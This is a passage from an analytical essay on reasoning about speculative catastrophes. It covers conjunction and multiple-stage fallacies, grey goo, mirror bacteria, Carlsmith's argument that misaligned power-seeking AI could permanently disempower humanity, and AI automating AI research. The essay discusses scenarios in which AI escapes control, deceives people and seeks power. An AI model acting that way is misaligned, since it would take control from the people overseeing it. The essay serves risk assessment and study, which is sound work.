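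No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may also have alerted some of them to a way relations could break down that they had not considered, which would be a good reason to give a higher figure. But this cannot explain the results when the same people compared both statements. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about Mr F, a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58 per cent thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the researchers asked other students about Mr F's heart attack and the age of an unrelated Mr G, only 29 per cent made the error.

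The difference suggests that a plausible connection between two events causes much of the error in estimating how likely they are to occur together. Heart attacks are fairly common among older men, and Tversky and Kahneman think people let that conditional probability influence their estimate of the combination. Similarly, someone might find it easy to believe that an escaped replicator would spread, and forget to ask how likely it is that anyone would build one.

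The strength of the conjunction effect depends on the example participants are given. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated a later experiment of this kind with 1,032 participants and two fictional characters, Linda and James, and found no effect for James.

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between gambles. One gamble paid out if a person drew a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90 per cent were red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred this to a 50 per cent chance of winning, although its probability is only 48 per cent. Most also preferred the 50 per cent chance to a gamble on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which 10 per cent were red, which has a probability of 52 per cent. Their judgments stayed too close to the probability of a single draw, so they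 overestimated the chance that all the events would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

These experiments support the critics of speculative risks. A story about a superintelligence becomes more convincing when the narrator explains how it escapes, whom it deceives and which weapons it uses, but each added detail makes the story less probable. A listener who finds such a story persuasive therefore has reason to lower their estimate of its probability.

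But Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people who judge probabilities by imagining scenarios tend to rate a sequence of likely steps as more probable than an equally probable outcome that many unlikely events could cause. Their example of such an outcome was the failure of a careful plan. Someone could therefore overestimate the probability of one vivid account of an AI catastrophe while underestimating the total risk from all the ways one could happen.

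### The multiple-stage fallacy

People who know about the conjunction fallacy can overcorrect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could destroy humanity, described this mistake in 2016 and called it the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages that lead to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them and gets a number that is far too small. Yudkowsky blames three errors:

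- **Ignoring what earlier stages would reveal.** People use the probability of each stage on its own, or do not adjust it enough for the supposition that every earlier stage has happened.
- **Leaving out other routes.** An outcome may not need every stage on the list, because there may be another way to reach it.
- **Avoiding extreme probabilities.** People hesitate to say that a stage is 99 per cent likely, so a long enough list makes almost anything look improbable. A sceptic who wants a low answer has a reason to add stages.

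Small amounts of caution at each stage can add up to a large error. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 90 per cent and someone divides it into 24 equally probable stages. Each stage would need a probability of about 99.6 per cent to give the right combined probability. A person who gave each stage 95 per cent, thinking that sounded confident enough, would get a combined probability of 29 per cent.

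Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote in August 2015 that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win the Republican presidential nomination. According to the article *Multiple stage fallacy*, the stages ran from an early "free-for-all" through the first contests in Iowa and New Hampshire to an "endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each. Multiplying six chances of 50 per cent gives about 1.6 per cent.

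By March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at 74 per cent. He won the nomination. Events with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low initial forecast was not unreasonable. The gap between 25 and 74 per cent is more revealing. A candidate who has passed four stages probably has support that also helps in the remaining two, so success at the different stages had a shared cause, as in the example of the easy technology.

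Silver later admitted a serious mistake but described it differently. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes him as writing that his early forecasts "weren't based on a statistical model". By his account, much of the problem was that he had guessed the probabilities. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, a commentary on Silver's forecast by the complex systems research institute NECSI, argues that forecasters need to understand how events depend on one another before choosing their assumptions. Neither criticism is a reason to stop dividing forecasts into stages.

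Yudkowsky also criticized an estimate by Jeff Kaufman, who had listed the things that could go wrong with cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that someone can revive them later. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed that nothing earlier had gone wrong, and that he had left out other routes to success because he thought one was much more likely than the rest. He also denied wanting a low answer. He said he would love cryonics to work, and that two friends had mostly convinced him it would until he tried the calculation. He wanted to see more examples of how the method performed before anyone called it a fallacy.

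Kaufman answered the charge that he ignored conditional probability, but he did not prove that his adjustments were large enough. A participant in the discussion noted that Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3 per cent chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that did happen, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also be more likely to find a way to revive people. Connections like that are hard to track across about thirty separate estimates.

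Another participant recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that ran forecasting tournaments, used this method "all the time". This is one person's recollection, and those forecasters could soon check many of their predictions against events, which people estimating the risk of human extinction cannot do. Still, it is a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way. A forecaster who does not divide a question into parts has to judge the whole story at once, and that is when a vivid story is most likely to mislead.

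In online debates in 2025 and 2026, people accused pessimists about AI of the fallacy too. A pessimist might say that developers must solve two dozen separate problems at the first attempt, and will therefore almost certainly fail. This is also a long chain, with success as the improbable outcome. Critics reply that someone could once have used the same reasoning to "prove" that no computer would ever make attractive pictures, since it would have to master hands, birds, colour and composition. But the same training improved all of these together.

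The pessimist can answer that developers did not get image generators right on the first attempt. Early versions made strange pictures, which did little harm, and developers had time to improve them. They would not have the same chance to learn if a single mistake with a superintelligence could be fatal. The chance of success depends not only on the number of problems, but also on whether one solution would deal with many of them and whether developers have a record of preventing problems or only of fixing them afterwards.

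### Several routes to the same outcome

A chain describes one route to a catastrophe, whereas a disjunctive risk can come about by any of several routes. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Joseph Carlsmith's account of AI risk as an example of a chain and Nate Soares's as one of a disjunctive risk. It adds that both models are simplifications, because a real disaster might happen either if A and B are both true or if C is true.

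If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one leads to disaster is 1 minus the probability that none does. With ten routes that each have a 5 per cent chance, the total is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Ruling out one route would lower it only to about 37 per cent, so a critic who shows that one route is far-fetched has done little to reduce the overall estimate.

Disjunctive arguments can overstate a risk, just as chains of assumptions can understate one. If each of the ten routes has a 1 per cent chance but is estimated at 5 per cent, the total comes out about four times too large. That error is easy to make because both chances can feel like "unlikely but possible", and the person making the argument can always think of another route. In practice, people rarely calculate the total. They say that a risk is disjunctive and leave the listener to assume that the total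 is high.

The total risk also depends on whether the routes share assumptions. If all ten routes depend on one breakthrough that has a 5 per cent chance of happening, the total risk cannot exceed 5 per cent. Listing ways for grey goo to start, such as an accident, an attack or a careless experiment, therefore adds little unless somebody can build the replicator that they all require.

People who don't calculate may make the opposite mistake and judge an outcome less likely when the ways it could happen are listed separately. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, told participants that they had a 58 per cent chance of getting an infection from a flea bite. Some participants read that one kind of flea caused all the infections. Others read about seven kinds, each with a 7 to 10 per cent chance, and this second group rated the infection less likely on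 average.

The effect came largely from a minority of participants, some of whom had averaged the seven figures instead of adding them. Those who mentioned the 58 per cent total when explaining their answers showed no effect. A list of routes can therefore mislead in either direction, and stating the total and showing how the routes add up to it remedies this.

### When the probability of each link is uncertain

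A person may give a link a probability of 60 per cent while thinking that 10 per cent and 95 per cent are also defensible. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates (2022) examined how such uncertainty affects a chain, using a survey of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. They estimated the probabilities of six links, adapted from Carlsmith's, between the invention of human-level AI and a catastrophe in which people permanently lose control of it. The average estimates for each link ranged from 57 to 97 per cent, and their product was 18.7 per cent.

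The survey also provides a small check on the multiple-stage fallacy. When Bates asked for the overall risk directly, the average answer was 23.2 per cent. The chain gave a lower figure, as Yudkowsky would expect, but not drastically lower. Both figures are based on the same people's opinions, so comparing them cannot show which is closer to the truth.

Bates then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, a computer randomly picked one respondent's answer to each of the six questions and multiplied the six answers. The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why people have found no alien civilisations. About half of the forecasts were below 3 per cent, and about one in twenty was 50 per cent or higher.

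Low forecasts were common because one low estimate changes the product of several probabilities more than one high estimate does. If six links each have a probability of 60 per cent, their combined probability is 4.7 per cent. Lowering one link to 10 per cent cuts the total to 0.8 per cent, while raising one to 100 per cent increases it only to 7.8 per cent, because the other five are still uncertain.

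Bates's headline figure was a risk of 1.6 per cent, but the ordinary mean of the same forecasts was about 9.7 per cent. The lower figure is Bates's approximation of the geometric mean of the odds. An exact calculation would convert each of the 5,000 probabilities to odds, multiply the odds together, take the 5,000th root and convert the result back to a probability. Some forecasters combine different people's opinions this way. The method gives more weight than the ordinary mean does to forecasts very close to zero.

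A simpler case shows how the two averages can differ. Suppose there are ten equally likely possibilities for what the world is like. The risk of disaster is 1 per cent in nine of them and 90 per cent in the other. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 2 per cent, but the probability of disaster is the ordinary mean, which is 0.9 × 1 per cent + 0.1 × 90 per cent, or 9.9 per cent.

Someone who must decide now, with no chance to learn more, should use the mean. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 million and a $5 million precaution would prevent it. The expected loss without the precaution is $9.9 million, so the precaution is worth buying even though the world is probably safe. Someone who used the 2 per cent figure would put the expected loss at about $2 million and wrongly reject the precaution.

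The whole distribution is useful when the funder can learn more before deciding. If a study could reveal whether this is the dangerous world, the funder would buy the precaution only if it were. The expected cost would fall from $5 million to $1.4 million, so the study would be worth up to $3.6 million. This supports Bates's recommendation that funders spend much more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low. It does not support ignoring the risk because it is probably low, nor does Bates suggest that.

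One weakness of Bates's method is that it treats the links as independent by picking each answer from a different person. Someone who is worried about one link may well be worried about the others too. If 30 per cent of respondents gave all five links in the easy technology example a probability of 0.9, and the rest gave them all 0.2, multiplying each person's own answers and averaging the results would give 17.7 per cent. Mixing the answers at random before multiplying would reduce the average to 1.2 per cent.

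The real survey showed a milder version of this. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the mean was about 17.3 per cent, compared with 9.7 per cent after mixing. Which figure is better depends on why people's answers are correlated. Mixing throws away information if the links share a cause, but it may remove a bias if some people are gloomy about every question. Both figures also depend on whether the six links are the right ones, which mixing cannot test.

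### A test for any list of assumptions

A reader can ask these questions about any such list, whether its author wants to show that a catastrophe is likely or that it is not:

1. **Does the outcome need every item?** Cross out any assumption that could be false while the catastrophe still happened.
2. **Does each probability suppose that all the earlier items are true?** Imagine that they have already happened, and ask what would best explain it.
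3. **Could one fact make several items true or false together?** If so, work out the total separately with and without that fact, then average the two totals according to how likely the fact is.
4. **Does the total survive a different division?** Merge some items or split others. If the answer changes a lot, the way the author divided the story is producing the result.
5. **Is there a specific reason to think any one item improbable?** If there is, it may matter more than the rest of the list. If there isn't, the low total may come from nothing more than a habit of choosing middling numbers.
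6. **What other routes lead to the same outcome?** Add their probabilities, without counting any overlap twice.

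## The assumptions behind grey goo

Grey goo needs roughly six assumptions to hold:

1. Machines can build objects by putting atoms or molecules in chosen places.
2. Someone can make a general assembler, which builds many different things in this way.
3. An assembler can copy itself without help.
4. It can live outdoors on the matter and energy it finds there.
5. It outgrows natural organisms and overcomes any defence.
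6. Someone releases it, by accident or on purpose.

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering collected the main technical objections to grey goo in an annex to their 2004 report. They cited the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley on the difficulty of building with single atoms, and the Harvard chemist George Whitesides on energy. They also raised the constant jostling of molecules, and pointed out that nobody knew of a machine of any size that could copy itself unaided.

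The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported that many participants at a workshop held for the study thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. A commentary in The New Atlantis (2004) replied that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's ideas. Experiments have since settled part of the dispute about building with single molecules, but they have done little to test the later assumptions.

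### Putting molecules in chosen places

Smalley published his objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. He pictured an assembler that held atoms with tiny fingers. A chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, so controlling them all would take many fingers. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too thick to fit into the space where the reaction happens. They would also be sticky, so an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off in the right place.

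Drexler answered in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains that letter and three further letters between the two men. Drexler denied that he had proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would hold a whole reactive molecule and bring it to the right spot, and the molecule's atoms would stay in place because they were bonded to one another. He added that enzymes and ribosomes don't need fingers either.

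Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he replied that enzymes work in water and that living things cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler's machines worked without water, Smalley argued, Drexler needed to explain their chemistry. Drexler said that conveyors and mechanical arms would bring molecules together, and that holding them in exact positions would prevent most unwanted reactions. In his final reply, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that very few reactions would work reliably.

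Smalley and Drexler both had interests at stake. Smalley feared that frightening stories would reduce public support for nanotechnology, and he accused Drexler of scaring children. More importantly, neither could point to an experiment that settled their disagreement.

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has now carried out experiments that bear directly on it. The company uses a variant of the scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally maps a surface by measuring a tiny electric current between the surface and a sharp tip. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) introduces this variant, in which the moving part is a flat silicon chip. Tall molecules standing on a second piece of silicon act as the sharp tips, and each can also add atoms to the chip or remove them.

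Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used this method to place carbon atoms two at a time, as they report in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They worked at 4 kelvin, about −269 °C. First they removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip's coating, leaving two reactive spots. They then stripped a protective iodine atom from one of the standing molecules, switched off the voltage and moved the chip towards the molecule in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair. The carbon bonded to the silicon and came away from the molecule when they moved the chip back.

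This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The team arranged nine carbon pairs in an X and added a second pair to one already in place, making a four-carbon chain.

The reaction was much less predictable on bare silicon. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that the same kind of molecule deposited its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many others it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. The researchers then shortened the molecule's legs and replaced a germanium atom with carbon to strengthen one bond. The new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

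Smalley was right that pushing molecules together can easily cause the wrong reaction. But Drexler had written that the remedy was to choose different conditions or molecules, and this worked without water, enzymes or fingers. Smalley's prediction that the list of possible operations would be short still holds, since the company's papers report only a few kinds.

### From eighteen atoms to an assembler

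The X contains 18 carbon atoms. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) estimated that a very simple replicator, with two mechanical arms and a basic computer, would need at least 70 million atoms. Robert Freitas had worked on the theory of such machines for years, and he also co-wrote the Ottawa papers.

| | Carbon patterns made in 2026 | Freitas's minimal replicator |
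|---|---|---|
| Size | 18 placed atoms | About 70 million atoms |
| Surroundings | Vacuum at −269 °C | Soil, air or living tissue |
| Control | Researchers with a laboratory microscope | A computer on board |
| Pace | A new image after each 50-picometre step | About a million placements a second for each arm |

Errors also accumulate. Cowie and colleagues built an eight-carbon pattern in four steps, which succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time when the previous step had worked. Multiplying these rates gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing the pattern. At 93 per cent a step, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts. Builders can repair some mistakes. Blue and colleagues, for example, removed stray silicon atoms from their chip as an early form of error correction. But an assembler would have to perform millions of operations unsupervised.

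Grey goo doesn't need an assembler that can build anything, so ruling out such an assembler doesn't rule out the catastrophe. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that his proposals do not include a universal assembler. Freitas pointed out that a replicator could specialise in making more of its own material. It would still need the versatility to break down wood, leaves, flesh and everything else it was supposed to consume, which is a demanding requirement.

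ARIA, a British research agency, is also funding the protein-based route that Smalley considered more realistic. Its £50 million programme, *Universal Fabricators*, funds 11 teams to use proteins to assemble inorganic and composite materials. If they succeed, they will weaken Smalley's claim that biological machinery is confined to something like "the meat and bone of biology". But better materials would not bring a free-living replicator much closer. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 commentary on the Ottawa experiments, traces them to more than two decades of theory about positioning molecules. Given that history, going from single reactions to a working assembler could take a long time, although AI may speed up the research.

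### Copying and feeding outdoors

Whitesides asked where a nanoscale machine would get its power. Freitas calculated that existing designs for nanomachines typically need between 10⁵ and 10⁹ watts per cubic metre, whereas living things use 10² to 10⁶. Ordinary rock supplies only a few millionths of a watt per cubic metre from its heat and natural radioactivity, so replicators could not get enough power from the Earth's crust to consume it.

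Living matter is a much better fuel. Freitas estimated that plants and animals on land hold about 100 million joules of chemical energy per square metre, at least ten times what full sunlight delivers in an eight-hour day. The energy for grey goo exists, but Freitas gave no design for the chemistry that would extract it. He also found that existing designs contain far more sulphur than living things do, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. A replicator that would otherwise copy itself in 100 seconds would then take more than an hour, while the fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes.

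Brownian motion is another difficulty, because molecules in air or water constantly knock small objects about. Physics World explains that cells use this motion to carry molecules to where they are needed, but a machine built like a tiny factory has to resist it. Drexler proposed bringing in parts on conveyors, leaving a margin for error and including spare components. Heat makes the problem worse. In Freitas's example, a nanoscale force sensor gives a false reading 0.2 per cent of the time near room temperature and 3 per cent at about 227 °C. The Ottawa team avoided most thermal motion by working in extreme cold, which a replicator in a forest could not do.

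Defenders of Drexler have a good reply to the objection that no machine can copy itself unaided. They point out that every bacterium does so. Bacteria are about a thousandth of a millimetre long, find their own energy and cope with Brownian motion. The laws of physics therefore don't forbid small replicators in general, and anyone who calls them impossible must mean a particular kind.

Bacteria copy themselves, but this does not show that a machine made of diamond-like material could. They grow from molecules that their own chemistry can handle, usually in water and within a limited range of temperature and acidity. No bacterium can eat everything, even though that ability would have been an enormous advantage over its rivals for billions of years. This is some evidence that an all-consuming replicator is very hard to make, but it isn't proof, because people have built things that evolution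 never produced, such as jet engines.

### Outgrowing the biosphere

Freitas asked how fast replicators could spread if all these problems were solved. He calculated that, ignoring heat, one machine that copied itself every 100 seconds and its descendants could convert the biosphere in about two hours. Heat makes this impossible for any design he thought likely. Converting living matter into machines would release about 100 million joules per kilogram, and releasing that heat too quickly would boil the water in the matter or burn the matter itself.

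The calculation is simple enough to check:

- The biosphere has a mass of about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting it would release about 5 × 10²³ joules.
- If the Earth's surface were 4 °C warmer, it would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more into space.
- At that rate, getting rid of the heat would take about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 20 months.

Faster replicators would make the planet hotter. By the same equation, they could finish in roughly two weeks at an average surface temperature of 100 °C, but satellites could detect the heat long before then. Very slow replicators would be harder to detect, but plants might grow back faster than the machines could consume them. Freitas estimated that replicators would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all living matter each year to outpace regrowth.

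The weakest part of the calculation is its figure for the heat released per kilogram. Drexler had suggested that an ideal process might release a thousand times less, which would shorten the twenty months to about 14 hours for the same 4 °C of warming. Freitas replied that no known design came close to this, and that early machines were unlikely to be much more efficient than enzymes. In a message headed *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, Peter McCluskey (2000) also questioned whether all the heat would have to slow the replicators down.

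Early detection would help only if people could respond. Freitas considered airborne "gray dust" that feeds on carbon dioxide and sunlight. It would block 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after 2 days, leaving about three and a half hours to act. He proposed catching the dust with a fine net large enough to cover the Earth, carried by about 88,000 tonnes of tiny robots launched from a million sites.

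To catch deliberate attacks early, Freitas also described a permanent watch by about 10²¹ microscopic robots, which would inspect every non-bacterial cell on Earth about once a year. In a May 2000 message titled *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, Eliezer Yudkowsky endorsed Hal Finney's objection that this watch would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, while the replicators it was meant to stop were less efficient than green plants. Crude replicators might therefore arrive long before anyone could build the defence. Freitas gave good physical reasons to doubt that grey goo could consume the world in days, but his confidence that people could stop it depends on their building the defence before the replicators arrive.

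### Accident and intent

An accident could happen if someone making useful products created a replicator without meaning to, or if someone built one on purpose and then failed to contain it.

*Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), by Chris Phoenix and Drexler, deals mainly with the unintended creation of grey goo. Drexler later drew on it when he said that manufacturers do not need self-copying machines. The paper proposes a desktop-sized factory in which fixed nanoscale machines make small parts and larger machines join them together. Such a factory could make another factory, but it could not move around or live on natural materials, and it would stop if people did not supply it.

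To turn this factory into grey goo, engineers would have to shrink it, make it mobile and enable it to find and digest food. Each change would take a great deal of work and make the factory worse at manufacturing. Nobody would do all of this by mistake. Freitas called for an immediate moratorium on experiments with free-living artificial replicators, but also thought one was highly unlikely to arise purely by accident.

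He saw a possible exception in deliberate attempts to create artificial life, perhaps using software that imitates evolution. Researchers who meant no harm could make a replicator and fail to contain it. The desktop factory makes such experiments unnecessary for industry, but scientists might still try them out of curiosity. Phoenix and Drexler argued that governments should ban building anything that resembles a dangerous replicator.

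A deliberate attack is harder to rule out because the attacker would want the features that a manufacturer avoids. It would also be more likely to succeed once begun. Freitas estimated that wind-borne replicators would take about a month to reach the whole world from a single accident, but only 40 minutes if an attacker released them at a million evenly spaced sites. Attackers could also let the machines multiply unnoticed and switch them to destruction later. The total risk therefore needs separate estimates for accident and attack, because the later steps have different probabilities in each.

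The weak point in the case for a deliberate grey goo attack is the attacker's motive. A weapon that consumes the biosphere also kills whoever uses it, so it has little value to an army. A small group that wanted to kill everyone would need to complete one of the hardest engineering projects ever attempted. Phoenix and Drexler expected nanotechnology to produce other weapons that were easier to build and more attractive to investors, and they worried more about an arms race in those. This reasoning is convincing while replicators remain extremely difficult to make, but it would weaken if desktop factories, or AI that could design products for them, gave many people the necessary skills.

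### Mirror-image bacteria

Biologists have recently examined another replicator that nobody has built, the mirror bacterium. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would be reversed.

Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned against creating one in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024 with a technical report of about 300 pages. Adamala had previously worked towards making a mirror cell herself. The scientists went through the chain of assumptions and looked for existing evidence on each:

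- **Could someone build it?** Chemists had already made large mirror-image proteins, and other researchers were trying to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts. Combining the two would probably take at least a decade and a great deal of money.
- **Could it feed itself?** A mirror bacterium could not digest many common nutrients, but some, such as glycerol, are the same in both forms. Scientists might also engineer it to use ordinary sugar.
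- **Would anything stop it?** Viruses that attack bacteria rely on molecules with the usual handedness, and so do many of the defences of people, animals and plants. These would probably work poorly against a mirror cell.
- **Could it spread widely?** The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* the same year against stopping research on mirror-image molecules. These molecules cannot reproduce, and because the body breaks them down slowly, they might make long-lasting medicines.

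The case of mirror bacteria is a strong reply to anyone who dismisses a replicator merely because it does not exist yet. Nobody had tested a mirror bacterium, but specialists could learn a lot about the assumptions from chemistry, ecology and immunology. Some of the assumptions came to look more likely than many of the specialists had expected. They also identified an easy precaution, which is not to build the cell, while few laboratories were trying to.

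The same evidence gives little reason to think grey goo is more likely. A mirror bacterium would be a reversed copy of something that already reproduces and survives outdoors, whereas the designers of grey goo would have to invent both abilities, using materials that no living thing is made of. The expected harm also differs, because mirror bacteria could kill by infecting organisms that had no effective defence. They would not need to eat everything or double every few minutes, so Freitas's limit on heat would offer no protection against them.

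## The assumptions behind a catastrophe from superintelligence

People who fear a catastrophe from AI have also written down what would have to be true for one to happen. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked how likely AI systems were to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He wrote out the argument so that people could disagree about particular steps.

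The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand, reasonably accurately, how gaining power over people would affect those plans. An AI that was better than any human at hacking and persuasion but bad at poetry could qualify, so the bar is lower than Bostrom's bar for superintelligence. In the table, systems with all three properties are "powerful agents", and they are "misaligned" if they would seek power in ways nobody intended because of a problem with their goals.

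| Premise | Probability, if the earlier premises are true | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful agents | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
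| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises. The table therefore shows one careful person's estimates from April 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

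The premises about alignment and disempowerment lower the total most. Someone who agreed with every other figure but put each of these two premises at 80 per cent would get a total of about 21 per cent.

### Doubts about the 5 per cent

Carlsmith warned that his own figures might suffer from the errors Yudkowsky described as the multiple-stage fallacy. But he added that an argument with very few steps can hide conditions that must hold.

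To check whether the number of steps had affected his answer, he merged the six premises into three. He gave 65 per cent to powerful agents becoming possible, 35 per cent to alignment being much harder, and 20 per cent to misaligned systems then causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6 per cent, so dividing the argument into six steps did not by itself produce the low figure. He admitted this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six.

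He accepted that the catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a powerful agent out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by mistake. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two to his estimate. The estimate also leaves out disasters in which AI does what its owners want and they use it to seize power.

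The figure is very sensitive to the probability assigned to each premise. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. Moderate disagreement about each premise is enough to produce that range, because six premises at 46 per cent each multiply to about 1 per cent, and six at 86 per cent multiply to about 40 per cent. Carlsmith's own best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

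He also worried, more generally, that he had mostly discussed the subject with people who already feared AI, and that the argument describes "a very specific way things could go", since visions of that kind usually turn out wrong. The second worry is close to what Ceglowski and Pinker believe. But he had already tried to allow for that doubt in his probabilities, so a critic who accepts his figures and then lowers the total because the story sounds far-fetched is counting it twice.

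### Whether anyone will build powerful agents

In 2021 Carlsmith thought there was a 35 per cent chance that powerful agents would still be impossible or unaffordable in 2070. That estimate now looks much too high, mainly because AI has begun to do much of the work of developing AI.

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on how much of its AI research AI itself performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies track this share. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than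 90 per cent of the work, but none of the work that Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

Anthropic based the measure on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much AI had contributed, so the ratings may be too generous. But a constant bias would not explain such a large rise in six months. The bias would have to have grown a great deal to account for most of the rise.

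When AI works under supervision, people may still make the most difficult decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on one such decision, choosing what to try next at a difficult point in a real research project. Claude's score against human researchers rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. The article also reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months, where it used to double every seven. At those rates, it grows about eightfold a year instead of roughly threefold.

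AI models perform less impressively on ordinary office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would judge a colleague's. The best two models scored 65 per cent on average. The researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because they favour tasks that are easy to grade and because developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with six newer models, none of which reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

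These results show that today's AI is uneven, as Kelly expected. They are only weak evidence against the first premise, which requires AI to excel at some powerful tasks by 2070, not to be a good all-round employee. A sceptic who relies on this unevenness must now argue that progress will stop just short of that goal for more than four decades.

The second premise, about incentives, has also held up. Carlsmith gave it only 80 per cent because he thought people might do most valuable work with narrow, specialised programs that don't plan. Instead, companies are competing to sell agents that use tools and work through long tasks alone. Governments could still weaken the incentives by banning or strictly limiting such systems, which is the best reason to keep the premise below 100 per cent.

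### How far AI could speed up its own development

Many accounts of an AI catastrophe include an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it far exceeds human ability. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that supporters of this idea rely on an assumption about growth that they have not justified. Better AI would help to make still better AI, but each improvement might also be harder to find than the last.

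In a simple model, AI does all the research and takes 12 months to double its own ability, after which it works twice as fast.

- If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much work, it takes 9 months. The one after takes less than 7, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. However many doublings there are, they all fit within four years, unless something else stops them.
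- If the next doubling needs 3 times as much work, it takes 18 months, and the one after takes 27. Five doublings take about 13 years, and progress keeps slowing down.

AI improves itself in both cases, but only the first is an explosion. Thorstad gives several reasons to expect something more like the second. Economists have found that keeping up the regular doubling of components on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A process with many parts can also speed up only as much as its slowest part allows, and chips face physical limits. Programs that play games such as chess have needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in strength.

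The chip doublings did, however, continue for decades as the industry hired more researchers. A company whose researchers are programs can add more by running more copies, if it has the computers. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, adds that an AI able to do science and engineering might pull ahead of people in many ways, and that any one of them, such as greater speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. If so, a single obstacle is less reassuring, but some obstacles, such as the slow experiments Kelly pointed to, affect every route.

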